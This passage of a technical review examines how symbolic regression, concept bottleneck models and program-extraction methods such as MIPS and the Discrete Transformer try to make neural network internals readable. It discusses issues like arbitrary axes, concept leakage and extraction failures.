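Each message component is then a weighted sum of the force components, as in a rotated code, except that the matrix can also stretch and skew the axes.

Real training data weaken this conclusion slightly. If every group has four particles, each particle receives three messages. Adding the same vector $\mathbf c$ to every message changes nothing as long as the node function subtracts $3\mathbf c$. The messages can therefore contain an arbitrary constant, and the recovered formulas do contain such constants.

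The matrix can also depend on the receiving particle. A network can make the same predictions by sending the force $m_1m_2/r^2$ and then dividing by the receiver's mass $m_1$, or by sending the acceleration $m_2/r^2$ directly. Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with their software library SymTorch and noticed that $m_1$ was missing from their formulas for the $1/r$ and $1/r^2$ forces. It is also missing from the corresponding formulas printed in 2020, so those messages look more like accelerations than forces.

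With 100 components, the equation $\mathbf f_k=A(\mathbf v)\,\mathbf e_k$ still holds in the ideal case, so a linear readout of the whole message recovers the force. But when the force is two-dimensional, the matrix maps 98 independent directions to zero, and the messages can vary along them without affecting predictions. A single component may therefore consist mostly of variation that has no effect on the node function's output.

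### Four kinds of message

Cranmer and colleagues compared four versions of the network. The standard version had 100 message components, and the bottleneck version had two or three, to match the number of dimensions in the simulation. The other two kept 100 components but added a penalty during training. One used an L1 penalty on the total absolute size of the messages, and the other used the KL penalty from variational autoencoders.

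The researchers took the two or three most variable components and fitted each as a weighted sum of the true force components. They then searched for a formula for the most variable one. The table covers four laws (charges, $1/r$, $1/r^2$ and springs), each in two and three dimensions.

| Network | Share of variance explained by the force ($R^2$) | Laws recovered, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.000 to 0.036 | 0 |
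| Bottleneck | 0.947 to 1.000 | 8 |
| L1 | 0.977 to 1.000, but 0.004 and 0.002 for charges | 6 |
| KL | 0.185 to 0.883 | 4 |

The standard network's low scores show that a formula for one component of a wide message is likely to miss the force law. The messages may still have contained the force, because the fit only predicted single components from the force. Predicting the force from all 100 components would be a better test of whether they did.

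Accurate predictions didn't guarantee readable messages. For charges in three dimensions, the L1 network had the lowest prediction error of the four (0.94, compared with 0.99 for the bottleneck), yet its main components had almost no linear relationship to the force. One possible reason is that the network can reduce the L1 penalty by shrinking all its messages and enlarging the node function's weights, which carried only a tiny penalty. Sparse autoencoders have to prevent the same workaround. Cranmer and colleagues make no general claim about when the method will fail.

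The bottleneck's success also owes something to the nature of forces. In these simulations, most forces act along the line between two particles, so in two dimensions they have the form $F(r)\,(\Delta x,\Delta y)/r$. Any weighted sum of the two components is

$$\frac{F(r)}{r}\,(\alpha\,\Delta x+\beta\,\Delta y)$$

The law $F(r)$ survives every choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For a $1/r^2$ force in three dimensions, for example, one bottleneck component gave

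$$\frac{0.021\,m_2\,\Delta x-0.077\,m_2\,\Delta y}{r^3}$$

The weights 0.021 and −0.077 reflect the network's arbitrary axes, but the dependence on distance is correct. In the earlier example, $x_1x_2$ and $x_3$ share no such factor, so mixing them hides both.

The counts of recovered laws are less reliable than they look. The search succeeded for the KL network's springs in three dimensions, where $R^2$ was only 0.214, but failed for its $1/r^2$ force in two dimensions, where $R^2$ was 0.770. For the same springs, PySR, which produced the counts, found the law, but Eureqa returned $0.57\,\Delta y+0.32\,\Delta z$, which does not depend on $r$.

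The rule for choosing a formula, again the largest drop in error for the added complexity, can also select one that is too simple. In the published list for the two-dimensional $1/r^2$ force, it selects $-142\,m_2\,\Delta y/r^3$ by a narrow margin over a longer formula that includes $\Delta x$ and has about a ninth of the error.

### Energies and dark matter

If a message is a single number, there are no axes to choose. Cranmer and colleagues built a version of the network that adds up one energy for each pair of particles, plus one for each particle, and derives the motion from the total. For charges, where the L1 penalty had failed, the search on the pair energy returned

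$$\frac{0.0019\,q_1q_2}{r}-0.0112-0.00143\,q_1-0.00112\,q_1q_2$$

The first term is the correct law. The others don't depend on position, so they have no effect on the motion.

The researchers then tried a problem with no known answer. Dark matter collects in clumps called halos, and the task was to predict how much more matter than average surrounds a halo from the properties of its neighbours. They trained an L1 network on a simulation with 215,854 halos. One of its 100 message components had a standard deviation of about $10^{-2}$, and all the others were below $10^{-8}$, so the penalty had reduced the message to one dimension without anyone setting that number. The resulting formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

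The new formula is more similar to the hand-designed one than it looks. The hand-designed formula adds up the mass of all halos within a fixed distance. The new one divides each neighbour's contribution by a constant plus a multiple of its distance raised to the power 20.3, which acts almost like a cutoff. Compared with the distance at which a neighbour counts at half weight, a neighbour 20% closer counts at 99% of full weight, and one 20% farther away counts at about 2%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from fitting the cutoff distance instead of fixing it in advance.

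The researchers also repeated the procedure without the densest 20% of halos and obtained a formula of the same form.

| | Error on the training halos | Error on the densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula extrapolates much better than the network it came from. This is useful for astronomy, but it also means the formula doesn't describe what the network does with dense halos. The researchers had refitted the constants to the halo data, so the formula is more a model of halos than an explanation of the network.

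### The repetition in 2026

Tan and colleagues trained the same four kinds of network on the same four laws, in two dimensions only. They added a fifth version that starts with 100 message components and removes them gradually during training, which they call pruning. For each network and law they searched for formulas for two message components, making eight formulas per network. (The 2020 counts also had a maximum of eight, but for one component in each of eight simulations.)

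| Network | Correct form, out of 8 | Correct with no qualification | Error: charges | Error: $1/r$ | Error: $1/r^2$ | Error: springs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 1 | 18.20 | 0.26 | 24.07 | 0.24 |
| Bottleneck | 8 | 6 | 19.12 | 0.25 | 25.25 | 0.16 |
| L1 | 6 | 3 | 18.06 | 0.32 | 21.67 | 0.20 |
| KL | 4 | 0 | 39.80 | 15.40 | 57.80 | 7.29 |
| Pruning | 8 | 6 | 19.40 | 0.28 | 23.77 | 0.23 |

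Some of the qualifications matter more than others. In all four of the KL network's successes, and the bottleneck's two successes for charges, one message contains $\Delta x$ and the other contains $\Delta y$, so each message conveniently carries one component of the force. The standard network's two formulas for springs both contain only $\Delta y$, so they omit the horizontal part of the force. Other formulas lack one of the displacements or have a small constant added to a term.

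Prediction error is again a poor guide to readability. The standard network predicted about as well as the bottleneck but gave half as many correct formulas. The KL network predicted very badly. Its error of 15.4 for the $1/r$ force exceeded the accelerations' standard deviation of about 9.4. For springs, its error was nearly as large as the standard deviation, yet both of its formulas had the correct form.

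### Does pruning find the right dimension?

Setting the width of a bottleneck requires knowing how many components the concept has. Pruning doesn't remove this requirement. It chooses which units to keep, but according to SymTorch's *API Reference*, the user has to supply the final number of units, which has no default. Tan and colleagues say that pruning avoids the requirement by discovering the best dimension automatically, but they also describe reducing the messages until their dimension matches that of the system, which requires someone to know when to stop.

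An investigator could prune to several different widths and look for a jump in the error. SymTorch's *Pruning Demo* shows why this needs care. It trains a network on data from the formula

$$y=2.5\,x_0^2-1.3\sin x_4$$

The network has a layer of 32 units followed by a single weighted sum, and the user tells the program to keep two units, one for each term. The average training error fell from 0.0025 with 18 active units to about 0.0018 with two, so it gave no sign that the layer was becoming too narrow. In fact one unit would have been enough, because it could carry the whole of $y$. The formulas for the two remaining units, leaving out one small term, were

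$$h_0=-9.18\,x_0^2+(x_0+3.79)\sin x_4,\qquad h_{21}=9.05\,x_0^2-4.99\sin x_4$$

The two units carry nearly the same mixture, with opposite signs. The second unit alone, after rescaling, accounts for 99.8% of the variance in the network's output. Combining both formulas using the final layer's weights gives about $2.57x_0^2-1.28\sin x_4$ plus small mixed terms, which is close to the true formula. The method therefore recovered the overall computation, but pruning to two units did not put the two terms in separate units.

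SymTorch keeps the units whose activity varies most, on the assumption that the network uses them most. The assumption can fail because a unit's effect also depends on the weights of the next layer. A unit that varies by 0.1 and has a weight of 100 contributes as much as one that varies by 10 and has a weight of 1. The 2020 study picked the most variable message components on the same assumption.

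### Correct equations in unfamiliar coordinates

Even a layer of exactly the right width can have arbitrary axes, as one of Tan and colleagues' other experiments shows. They simulated the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos with three variables:

$$\dot z_x=10\,(z_y-z_x),\qquad \dot z_y=z_x(28-z_z)-z_y,\qquad \dot z_z=z_xz_y-2.7\,z_z$$

The dots denote rates of change. They disguised the system by turning the three variables into ten observed ones, each a random weighted sum. They then trained a network that compresses the ten observations linearly to three units, predicts how those units change, and converts the prediction back to ten dimensions. The middle part was the target for PySR. For the first unit it found

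$$(11.59-0.14\,x_2)(x_2-x_0)+(0.82\,x_1+4.16)(0.50\,x_2+0.61\,x_0+x_1+7.09)-34.48$$

Here $x_0$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the activities of the three units. Multiplied out, this has nine terms, compared with seven in the three original equations. The formulas fit very well, with a mean squared error on later data from the same trajectory of 0.18% of the variance, compared with 0.09% for the network. Their error fell to 0.15% after the researchers retrained the linear compression while holding the formulas fixed.

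Tan and colleagues conclude that they recovered Lorenz-like dynamics up to a linear change of coordinates, but the equations themselves match only approximately. The formulas for the other two units contain products of three variables. The original equations contain products of at most two, and a linear change of coordinates cannot raise that number, so the extra terms must be errors of the network or the search. Recognising the Lorenz system also requires converting back to the original variables, which the researchers could do because they had transformed those variables themselves. Someone studying an unknown system would have only the long equations.

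The training loss includes what Tan and colleagues call a sparsity term, but it can't select better axes because it penalises the sum of the squared activities and the sum of their squared rates of change, and rotating the axes changes neither sum. The L1 penalty on the particle messages generally depends on the axes, but if forces are equally likely to point in every direction, its average is the same however the axes are rotated. One L1 network's message for springs accordingly contained $0.60\,\Delta x+1.36\,\Delta y$, a direction about 66 degrees from the horizontal.

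A preference for short equations could help choose the axes. The Lorenz test recreates a benchmark by Champion and colleagues (2019), whose autoencoder builds its equations from as few terms as possible. Unlike PySR, their method requires the investigator to list the possible terms in advance.

The difficulty is smaller if the outputs already have meanings. *Scientific Machine Learning-assisted Model Discovery from Telemetry Data* (2026) uses a neural network to correct an existing model. The method keeps the largest corrections, retrains the network, removes inputs with little influence, and then runs PySR. The resulting formula corrects a model that people already understand, so nobody has to work out what the formula's output means.

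### Formulas in place of language-model layers

Tan and colleagues also tried narrowing layers that weren't designed to be narrow. Qwen2.5-1.5B is a small language model with 28 blocks, each containing a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that takes in 1,536 numbers, expands them to 8,960 and returns 1,536. Symbolic regression can't handle that many variables, so they used principal component analysis to keep only the 32 directions along which the inputs vary most and the 8 along which the outputs vary most. They then used PySR to find eight formulas for each MLP, one for each output direction.

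They measured the damage by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among when it predicts the next token. The original model's perplexity was just under 11. The table shows how much it rose when they replaced MLPs with formulas, when they projected the inputs and outputs but kept the MLPs, and when they removed the MLPs. They started with the layers whose replacement did the least harm.

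| MLPs changed | Formulas | Projection only | MLPs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 3.42 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 |

Tan and colleagues attribute most of the increase in perplexity to the projection. In a run with three evenly spaced layers, perplexity rose by 3.11 with the projection alone and by 3.14 with the formulas, so they attribute only 1% of the increase to the formulas. They also report that the two increases are nearly identical in most of the wider set of runs. This holds for one to three layers, but from four layers onwards perplexity rises less with the formulas than with the projection alone. Subtracting one increase from the other would then give the formulas a negative share, so the 1% figure doesn't generalise.

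In the model's second layer, nearly all the damage came from the formulas rather than the projection. The projection alone raised perplexity by 4.8, and adding the formulas brought the increase to 1,982.

The formulas preserved little of the MLPs' function. Replacing one MLP caused about four-fifths as much harm as removing it, and replacing ten caused about half as much as removing all ten. The main benefit was speed. Replacing three MLPs let the model process 7.4% more tokens per second, almost the same gain as removing them.

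These formulas explain little, even where they are accurate, because their variables are principal components. Each component is a weighted sum of 1,536 activities, and the procedure does not ensure that these sums mean anything.

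## Layers whose units are named concepts

The most direct way to make a layer's units meaningful is to decide in advance what each one should stand for. People list the concepts they care about, label the training examples with them, and train each unit of one layer to represent one concept. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea and gave it its current name.

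### From concepts to an answer

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, $g$, turns an input into one score for each concept. The second, $f$, computes the answer from those scores alone:

$$\hat{\mathbf c}=g(\mathbf x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat{\mathbf c})$$

Anyone who disagrees with a score can replace it and see how the answer changes. Suppose a model grades arthritis in knee x-rays from two concepts, joint narrowing and bone spur size, each rated from 0 to 3. Let $f$ be 0.6 times the narrowing score plus 0.4 times the spur score. An x-ray that scores 1 for narrowing and 3 for spurs has a severity of 1.8. If a radiologist sees that the spur is actually a flaw in the image and changes its score to 0, the severity falls to 0.6.

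The labels also fix the axes, which an unlabelled narrow layer leaves undetermined. In the earlier rotated code, one unit carried $(u-v)/\sqrt2$. If that unit has to match the label $u$, and the two concepts are independent with variance 1, the mixture has a mean squared error of 0.59, while $u$ itself has zero error. A symbolic search on $f$ would then return a formula with named variables, but $g$, which is usually much larger, would remain unexplained.

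Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- Independent training fits $g$ to the concept labels and $f$ to the true concepts, and connects them only afterwards.
- Sequential training fits $g$ first, then fits $f$ to the scores that $g$ produces.
- Joint training fits both at once, minimising the error in the answer plus $\lambda$ times the error in the concepts.

The knee experiments used 36,369 x-rays, labelled with ten clinical concepts and a grade from 0 to 3. The bird experiments used 11,788 photographs of 200 species, labelled with 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour. The knee errors in the table are root mean square errors.

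| Training | Knee grade | Bird species | Knee concepts | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, but it did reduce it somewhat on the bird task. The ordinary network had no concept units, so its concept errors were measured using linear readouts of its layers. It either represented these concepts less precisely than the bottleneck network or stored them in a form that a linear readout does not capture.

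To simulate an expert's corrections, the researchers replaced predicted concepts with true ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error in the predicted grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model did best, as one would expect, because its $f$ was trained on true concepts. Corrections did not help the joint model for birds, and they slightly increased the error of a joint knee model trained with very little weight on the concept labels.

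Labeling the concepts takes a lot of work. The bird dataset needs about 1.3 million labels, one for each attribute of each photograph. The list of concepts is also fixed before training, so the layer can't reveal a concept that nobody thought of. The particle networks described earlier learned messages that resembled forces, although they were not given the forces during training. A concept bottleneck would have needed the forces as labels, and anyone who had those could have fitted a formula to them directly, without a network.

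### How a score can carry more than its concept

A concept score is usually a probability between 0 and 1, and its exact value can carry information that has nothing to do with the concept. Researchers call this leakage. Cats and dogs both have fur, for example, so the true concept "fur" can't tell them apart. But suppose a jointly trained model gives fur a score of 0.98 for cats and 0.96 for dogs. Both scores are correct when rounded, and $f$ can compute

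$$100\,(\text{fur}-0.97)$$

which is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. With equal numbers of each, the average concept loss (the negative logarithm of the score) is 0.03051. A score of 0.97 for every animal would give 0.03046. The concept labels therefore barely discourage the leak, while the answer improves from a coin toss to perfect accuracy.

A symbolic search on $f$ would find the rule that an animal is a cat if its fur score exceeds 0.97. This rule describes $f$ correctly but would mislead anyone who took the score to mean only fur. Expert correction also fails, because when an expert confirms that a dog has fur by setting its score to 1, $f$ classifies the dog as a cat.

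Several scores can also leak together. In the next table, the four patterns are equally common:

| Animal | Fur score | Tail score |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Cat | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Dog | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Dog | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The two scores together determine the species, but neither alone carries any information about it. This is the exclusive-or code described earlier, and it appears in a layer that was supposed to hold one concept per unit.

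In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found strong evidence of leakage by training knee models with only one concept. When that was the tenth concept, a model given its true value had an error of 0.80, and an independently trained bottleneck had an error of 0.79. The jointly trained model's error was 0.44, close to its error of 0.42 with all ten concepts. Its single concept unit, which was supposed to measure one clinical feature, therefore carried most of the information the model needed to predict the grade.

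Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which pixels influenced each bird concept. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, even with independent training, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. This evidence is weaker because such maps can be unreliable, as the researchers acknowledge. Another possible explanation is how the birds were labelled. Koh's team used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes, so a network could get the wing pattern right by recognising the species from any part of its body.

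In Margeloiu and colleagues' results, sequential training had a lower error than the true concept for nine of the ten concepts and the same error for the other. They judged it to be about as good as the true concepts, which would mean little leakage, but the lower errors suggest otherwise. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential training can leak. They trained a network to score whether a handwritten digit was a 4 or a 5, using images that contained neither. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores, and its accuracy was 69%. The true concepts would have allowed only guessing, with an accuracy of 50%, because they were "no" for every image.

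The first network's scores encoded whether a digit was odd, although nothing had encouraged the network to do this. The scores depended on how far an image lay from each concept's boundary, so they preserved much of its position along the images' main axis of variation. That position alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

In another experiment, three independent numbers were each positive or negative, and the task was to say whether at least two were positive. Mahinpei and colleagues gave the network concept labels for only two of the signs. When those two differ, the answer depends on the third. Predicting from the two true signs therefore gives an AUC (the chance that a random positive example outranks a random negative one) of only 0.875. The joint network reached 0.999, so its two concept scores had to carry information about the third number as well. Adding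 a spare unit for the missing concept did not solve the problem, because the unit did not consistently learn it. In a separate test on digits, forcing the concept representations to be uncorrelated also failed.

### Measuring and reducing leakage

Leakage is easy to overlook because it doesn't lower accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures it by training two linear classifiers to predict the answer, one from the true concepts and one from the predicted scores. If the classifier trained on the scores does better, that indicates leakage. But a linear classifier can't fully capture the exclusive-or pattern, so this test may underestimate joint leakage. The choice of classifier also mattered in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, where Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimated the extra information in concept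 representations. They got the most reliable results from XGBoost, a nonlinear method based on decision trees. They tested their measure mainly on synthetic data, where the right answer is easier to establish.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs on two published measures. Concept-task leakage is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the answer than the concept's true value does. Interconcept leakage makes a similar comparison for a pair of concepts. It is the information that their predicted scores share, minus the information that their true values share.

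| Design | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings (CEM) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based (ECBM) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

These figures come from one training run per design, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The energy-based model predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its low scores don't show that its bottleneck is better. Both measures would also be zero for the four patterns of cats and dogs above, because neither score alone gives any information about the species and the two scores are independent of each other. Yet the two scores together determine the species.

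Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to prevent leakage by training $f$ on the true concepts and giving it only zeros and ones as input, so that it cannot learn to use small differences between scores. These "hard" models tend to be less accurate because they predict each concept separately, which can produce impossible combinations such as fur and scales, and because they lack any information that the list of concepts omits.

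To address the first problem, the researchers predicted the concepts one after another, using the earlier predictions to make each new one. The table shows their results for birds, where $\lambda$ is again the weight on the concept labels.

| Model | All 112 concepts correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft scores, joint, $\lambda=0.1$ | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft scores, joint, $\lambda=0.01$ | 0.1% | 82.1% |
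| Hard concepts | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard concepts, one after another | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The soft model with $\lambda=0.01$ almost never got every concept right but still identified most species. Soft joint models also got worse as the researchers corrected their concepts, while hard models improved. The network in the last row may have recognised the species first and derived the attributes from it, since all birds of a species share the same labels and the two accuracies are almost equal.

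*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a different remedy. Ordinary training requires only that each unit predict its concept, so the unit's activity can also carry other information. The paper's "minimal" models are also trained to predict each unit's activity from its concept. Since every cat and dog has fur, the best prediction for the fur unit is 0.97 for all of them, and the scores of 0.98 and 0.96 both count as errors. If training removed these errors completely, joint leakage would disappear, because each unit would vary only with its own concept.

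### Side channels

When important concepts are missing from the list, hard concepts limit accuracy. Havasi and colleagues therefore added a side channel, a set of unlabelled on-off units that $f$ can use alongside the named concepts. They used 100 such units for birds and 20 for a task that predicted a warning score for hospital patients. To measure how much of the relevant information the named concepts $c$ supply, they defined a completeness score:

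$$C=\frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)}$$

The numerator is the information that the concepts carry about the answer $y$, and the denominator is the information about $y$ that the concepts and the input $x$ carry together. For example, identifying one of four equally common species takes two bits. If the input determines the species but the named concepts only narrow it down to two, they supply one bit and $C$ is 0.5. The other bit has to come through unnamed units, which may again encode it in a distributed way.

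A side channel can also undermine correction. Koh and colleagues warned that it might carry information about a named concept, so changing the concept's score would leave that information in the side channel unchanged. Havasi and colleagues didn't find this in their tests. Corrections to the hospital model worked as well with a side channel and only some of the concepts as with the full list. For birds, corrections were less effective when the researchers corrected only one or two groups of concepts.

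*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) limits the side channel by switching it off at random during training, which encourages the model to use the named concepts where it can. Users can also switch the channel off after training to get an answer based on concepts alone.

### Language models

Language models need far more concepts than anyone can label by hand. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues had ChatGPT list concepts for each class in a text classification task, then used a smaller model to score how well each text matched each concept. The resulting classifier was 90.1% accurate on film reviews, or 94.1% with a correction step, compared with 94.6% for an ordinary classifier.

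That step uses the text's correct class label to set a concept's target to zero whenever the concept belongs to a different class. If "overpriced" is on the list for negative reviews, its unit learns to output zero for a positive review that complains about the price. The targets therefore contain information about the class, so the gain in accuracy is poor evidence that the concepts are sufficient.

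Sun and colleagues also adapted Llama 3 8B to generate text through named units plus an unnamed layer. The version for news had only four named units, one for each topic, so the unnamed layer had to supply almost everything else needed to write a sentence. To keep topic information out of the unnamed layer, they trained a linear classifier to detect the topic from that layer and trained the layer to defeat the classifier. They then set one named unit to 100 and the others to zero and checked whether the text matched the chosen topic. It did in 85% of cases, compared with 52% without this adversarial training. On a dataset with 14 classes, the figures were 76% and 21%. These tests show that the named units can control the topic, but not how much they contribute at ordinary activity levels. A linear classifier would also miss topic information that the unnamed layer stored nonlinearly.

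The largest example from 2026 is Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. It has over 33,000 named concepts, which an automatic system assigned to about 11 billion passages of training text. Just before the model chooses a word, it splits its activity vector into three parts:

$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon$$

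Here $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of directions for named concepts, $\hat u$ is a similar sum for many more unnamed ones, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. During training, the researchers sometimes replaced the predicted concepts with the labelled ones to reduce leakage, and sometimes dropped the remainder so that the model would not depend on it. On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of comparable open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

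The score for each possible next word is a linear function of $h$, so it divides exactly into contributions from the three parts. This doesn't show that the concepts matter, because $\varepsilon$ is defined as whatever the other two parts miss. The three parts therefore always add up to the original vector, and the layer doesn't block any information in the finished model.

Madsen and colleagues therefore measured how large the contributions were. With signs ignored, named and unnamed concepts together accounted for 87.6% of the total, somewhat below the 91.5% they had extrapolated from smaller models. That leaves 12.4% for the remainder, but the share of the named concepts alone can't be worked out from this figure. If named concepts contributed 1 to a word's score, unnamed ones 6 and the remainder 1, the result would be almost the same, 87.5%, although only an eighth of the score would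 come from named concepts.

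## Networks built to keep variables separate

A concept bottleneck controls what the units of one layer mean but leaves the rest of the network unexplained. Some researchers instead constrain the whole network so that each step of its computation handles only a few separate variables. Symbolic regression can then describe the steps one at a time, and the formulas fit together into a program. An earlier method extracts programs from ordinary recurrent networks, which mix variables together in the way these designs try to avoid.

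### Finding integers in a hidden state

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. After each item $\mathbf x_i$ it updates a list of activities, the hidden state $\mathbf h_i$, and computes an output from it:

$$\mathbf h_i=f(\mathbf h_{i-1},\mathbf x_i),\qquad \mathbf y_i=g(\mathbf h_i)$$

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, trained such networks on tasks with whole numbers or bits, such as adding the last two numbers in a list. Their method, MIPS, turns a network into Python code in four steps:

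1. It looks for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly on test data.
2. It changes the coordinates of the hidden state to make the weights simpler.
3. It assigns a list of integers or bits to each hidden state.
4. It writes $f$ and $g$ as lookup tables over those integers or bits, and searches for a short formula for each table.

The third step has to undo a distributed code. Michaud and colleagues found that networks tend to store $n$ integers in $n$ dimensions, but along skewed directions and with a constant offset. The hidden states then lie on a lattice, a regular grid of points:

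$$\mathbf h=A\mathbf k+\mathbf b$$

Here $\mathbf k$ is the list of integers, the columns of $A$ are the directions of the grid, and $\mathbf b$ is the offset. The "integer autoencoder" has to find all three from the hidden states alone.

In one dimension, the method searches for the largest step that divides every gap between points. The points 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 have gaps of 1.5, 3 and 1.5, so the step is 1.5. The points are 1.5 times the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5, plus 0.2. The missing point for 3 doesn't affect the result.

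In two dimensions, the algorithm uses areas instead of gaps. Suppose a network stores the latest number $k_1$ along (2, 1) and the previous number $k_2$ along (0, 3). Three differences between its hidden states might be (2, 4), (4, 5) and (2, −2). Each pair of differences spans a parallelogram, and the three areas are 6, 12 and 18. Their greatest common divisor, 6, is the area of the grid's smallest cell. The first two differences span a cell of that size, so they generate the whole grid. The algorithm then repeatedly subtracts one vector from the other until neither gets shorter, giving (2, 1) and (−2, 2).

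The second vector is (−2, 2) rather than the network's (0, 3), because (−2, 2) is shorter. In the new axes the two integers are $k_1+k_2$ and $k_2$, so the method has found the grid but not the original variables. This is a milder version of the problem with rotated codes. Integers rule out most changes of axes but still allow infinitely many. For example, they rule out changing from $k_1$ and $k_2$ to their sum and difference, which would leave half the grid points unused. When $f$ is linear, MIPS can avoid choosing among the possible axes by reading the directions from the weights.

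The second step also affects how readable the program is. The program for adding the last five numbers is correct with or without this step. Without it, the program had five variables that started at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, and it subtracted one of them from 483 to get each answer. With it, each variable held one of the last five numbers, and the program added them up.

To decode bits, MIPS groups the hidden states into clusters, tries every way of labelling them, and keeps the labels that give the shortest program. A network that added two binary numbers had four clusters, one for each combination of an output bit and a carry bit. The resulting program was column addition in binary. The number of possible labellings rises from 24 for two bits to about $2\times10^{13}$ for four, so this search works only for very small states.

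MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had excluded any task that the networks couldn't learn perfectly, so the other 30 were failures of extraction. More than half of the solved tasks were linear, such as repeating an earlier number or adding recent ones. The researchers describe two main kinds of failure. In some networks, noise and nonlinearity distorted the grid, which put a few wrong integers in the lookup table. A person could still spot the formula, but the search failed because it needed an exact match. Other networks had no grid because they stored information in continuous quantities, for example to report which digit had occurred most often.

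### A transformer with one slot per variable

In an ordinary transformer, every layer adds its output to a shared vector, so different quantities can overlap. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, designed a version, the Discrete Transformer, that keeps them apart:

- Each position in the sequence has a list of single numbers, one per variable. A layer appends its results to the list and never adds them to existing entries.
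- Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, only copies. Each attention head picks one position and copies a number from it.
- Small blocks do the arithmetic. Each normally reads two numbers from the list and returns one.
- The output is a weighted sum of the final list.

Training by small adjustments can't handle all-or-nothing choices directly, so the network starts with blends of all the options. Lowering a "temperature" setting from 10 to 0.1 gradually concentrates each blend on one option.

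After training, Zhang and colleagues test whether each head copies from a fixed number of positions back or picks the largest or smallest number in a recent window. They use PySR to find a formula for each arithmetic block, then trace the computation backwards from the output and assemble the formulas into a program.

One task was to compute the parity of the last two bits, the same exclusive-or that served earlier as the example of a joint code. Let $a$ be the current bit and $b$ the previous one. In the recovered program, two heads each copy $b$, and one arithmetic block computes

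$$v=3.57\,(b-0.41)(a-0.41)-0.61$$

The output is

$$y=-0.56\,v+0.17\,a+0.10\,b+0.07\,b$$

Multiplying this out gives about $0.99(a+b)-2.00\,ab+0.01$. The small discrepancies come from printing the constants to two decimal places, and Zhang and colleagues simplify the program to

$$y=a+b-2ab$$

The block's value $v$ is roughly $3.57ab-1.46(a+b)$, which is not parity, and the output layer has to add back some of $a$ and $b$. So although separate slots prevent variables from overlapping, the network can still divide a concept arbitrarily between a block and the output layer.

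Recovering an exact formula is also less impressive here because there are only four possible pairs of bits, and an expression with a constant and terms in $a$, $b$ and $ab$ can match any function of them. On bits, $(a-b)^2$ gives the same answers as the recovered program. The program correctly describes what the network does with bits, but we learn little about the network from the program's particular form.

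### Where the Discrete Transformer fails

The table shows how the extracted programs performed. A task counts as solved if the accuracy was 1.00 after rounding.

| Task group | Tasks | Solved | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear arithmetic | 8 | 6 | division by 3: 0.67; motion in a magnetic field: 0.02 |
| Nonlinear composition | 16 | 14 | balanced parentheses: 0.98; binary addition: 0.99 |
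| Continuous dynamics | 5 | no accuracy score | root mean square errors from 0.0000004 to 0.009 |

In all four failures, the network itself had an error about as large as the program's, so the extraction had worked but the network hadn't learned the task. On division by 3, for example, both had a root mean square error of about 0.47. With MIPS, the networks had learned every task, but the extraction method failed on half of them. The constraints therefore made programs easier to extract but networks harder to train.

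Division by 3 is hard for this design because long division requires carrying a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 from one digit to the next. The network has access to its earlier answers, but the latest digit of the answer doesn't determine the remainder. A running total is easier because the previous answer contains everything the next step needs from earlier steps.

Restricting each block to two inputs has a similar drawback. On the parity of three bits, a small network with two-input blocks had an error of 0.469, little better than guessing. With three-input blocks, the error was almost zero. Two-input blocks could in principle solve the task by combining two of the bits in one layer and adding the third in the next, but training didn't produce this solution.

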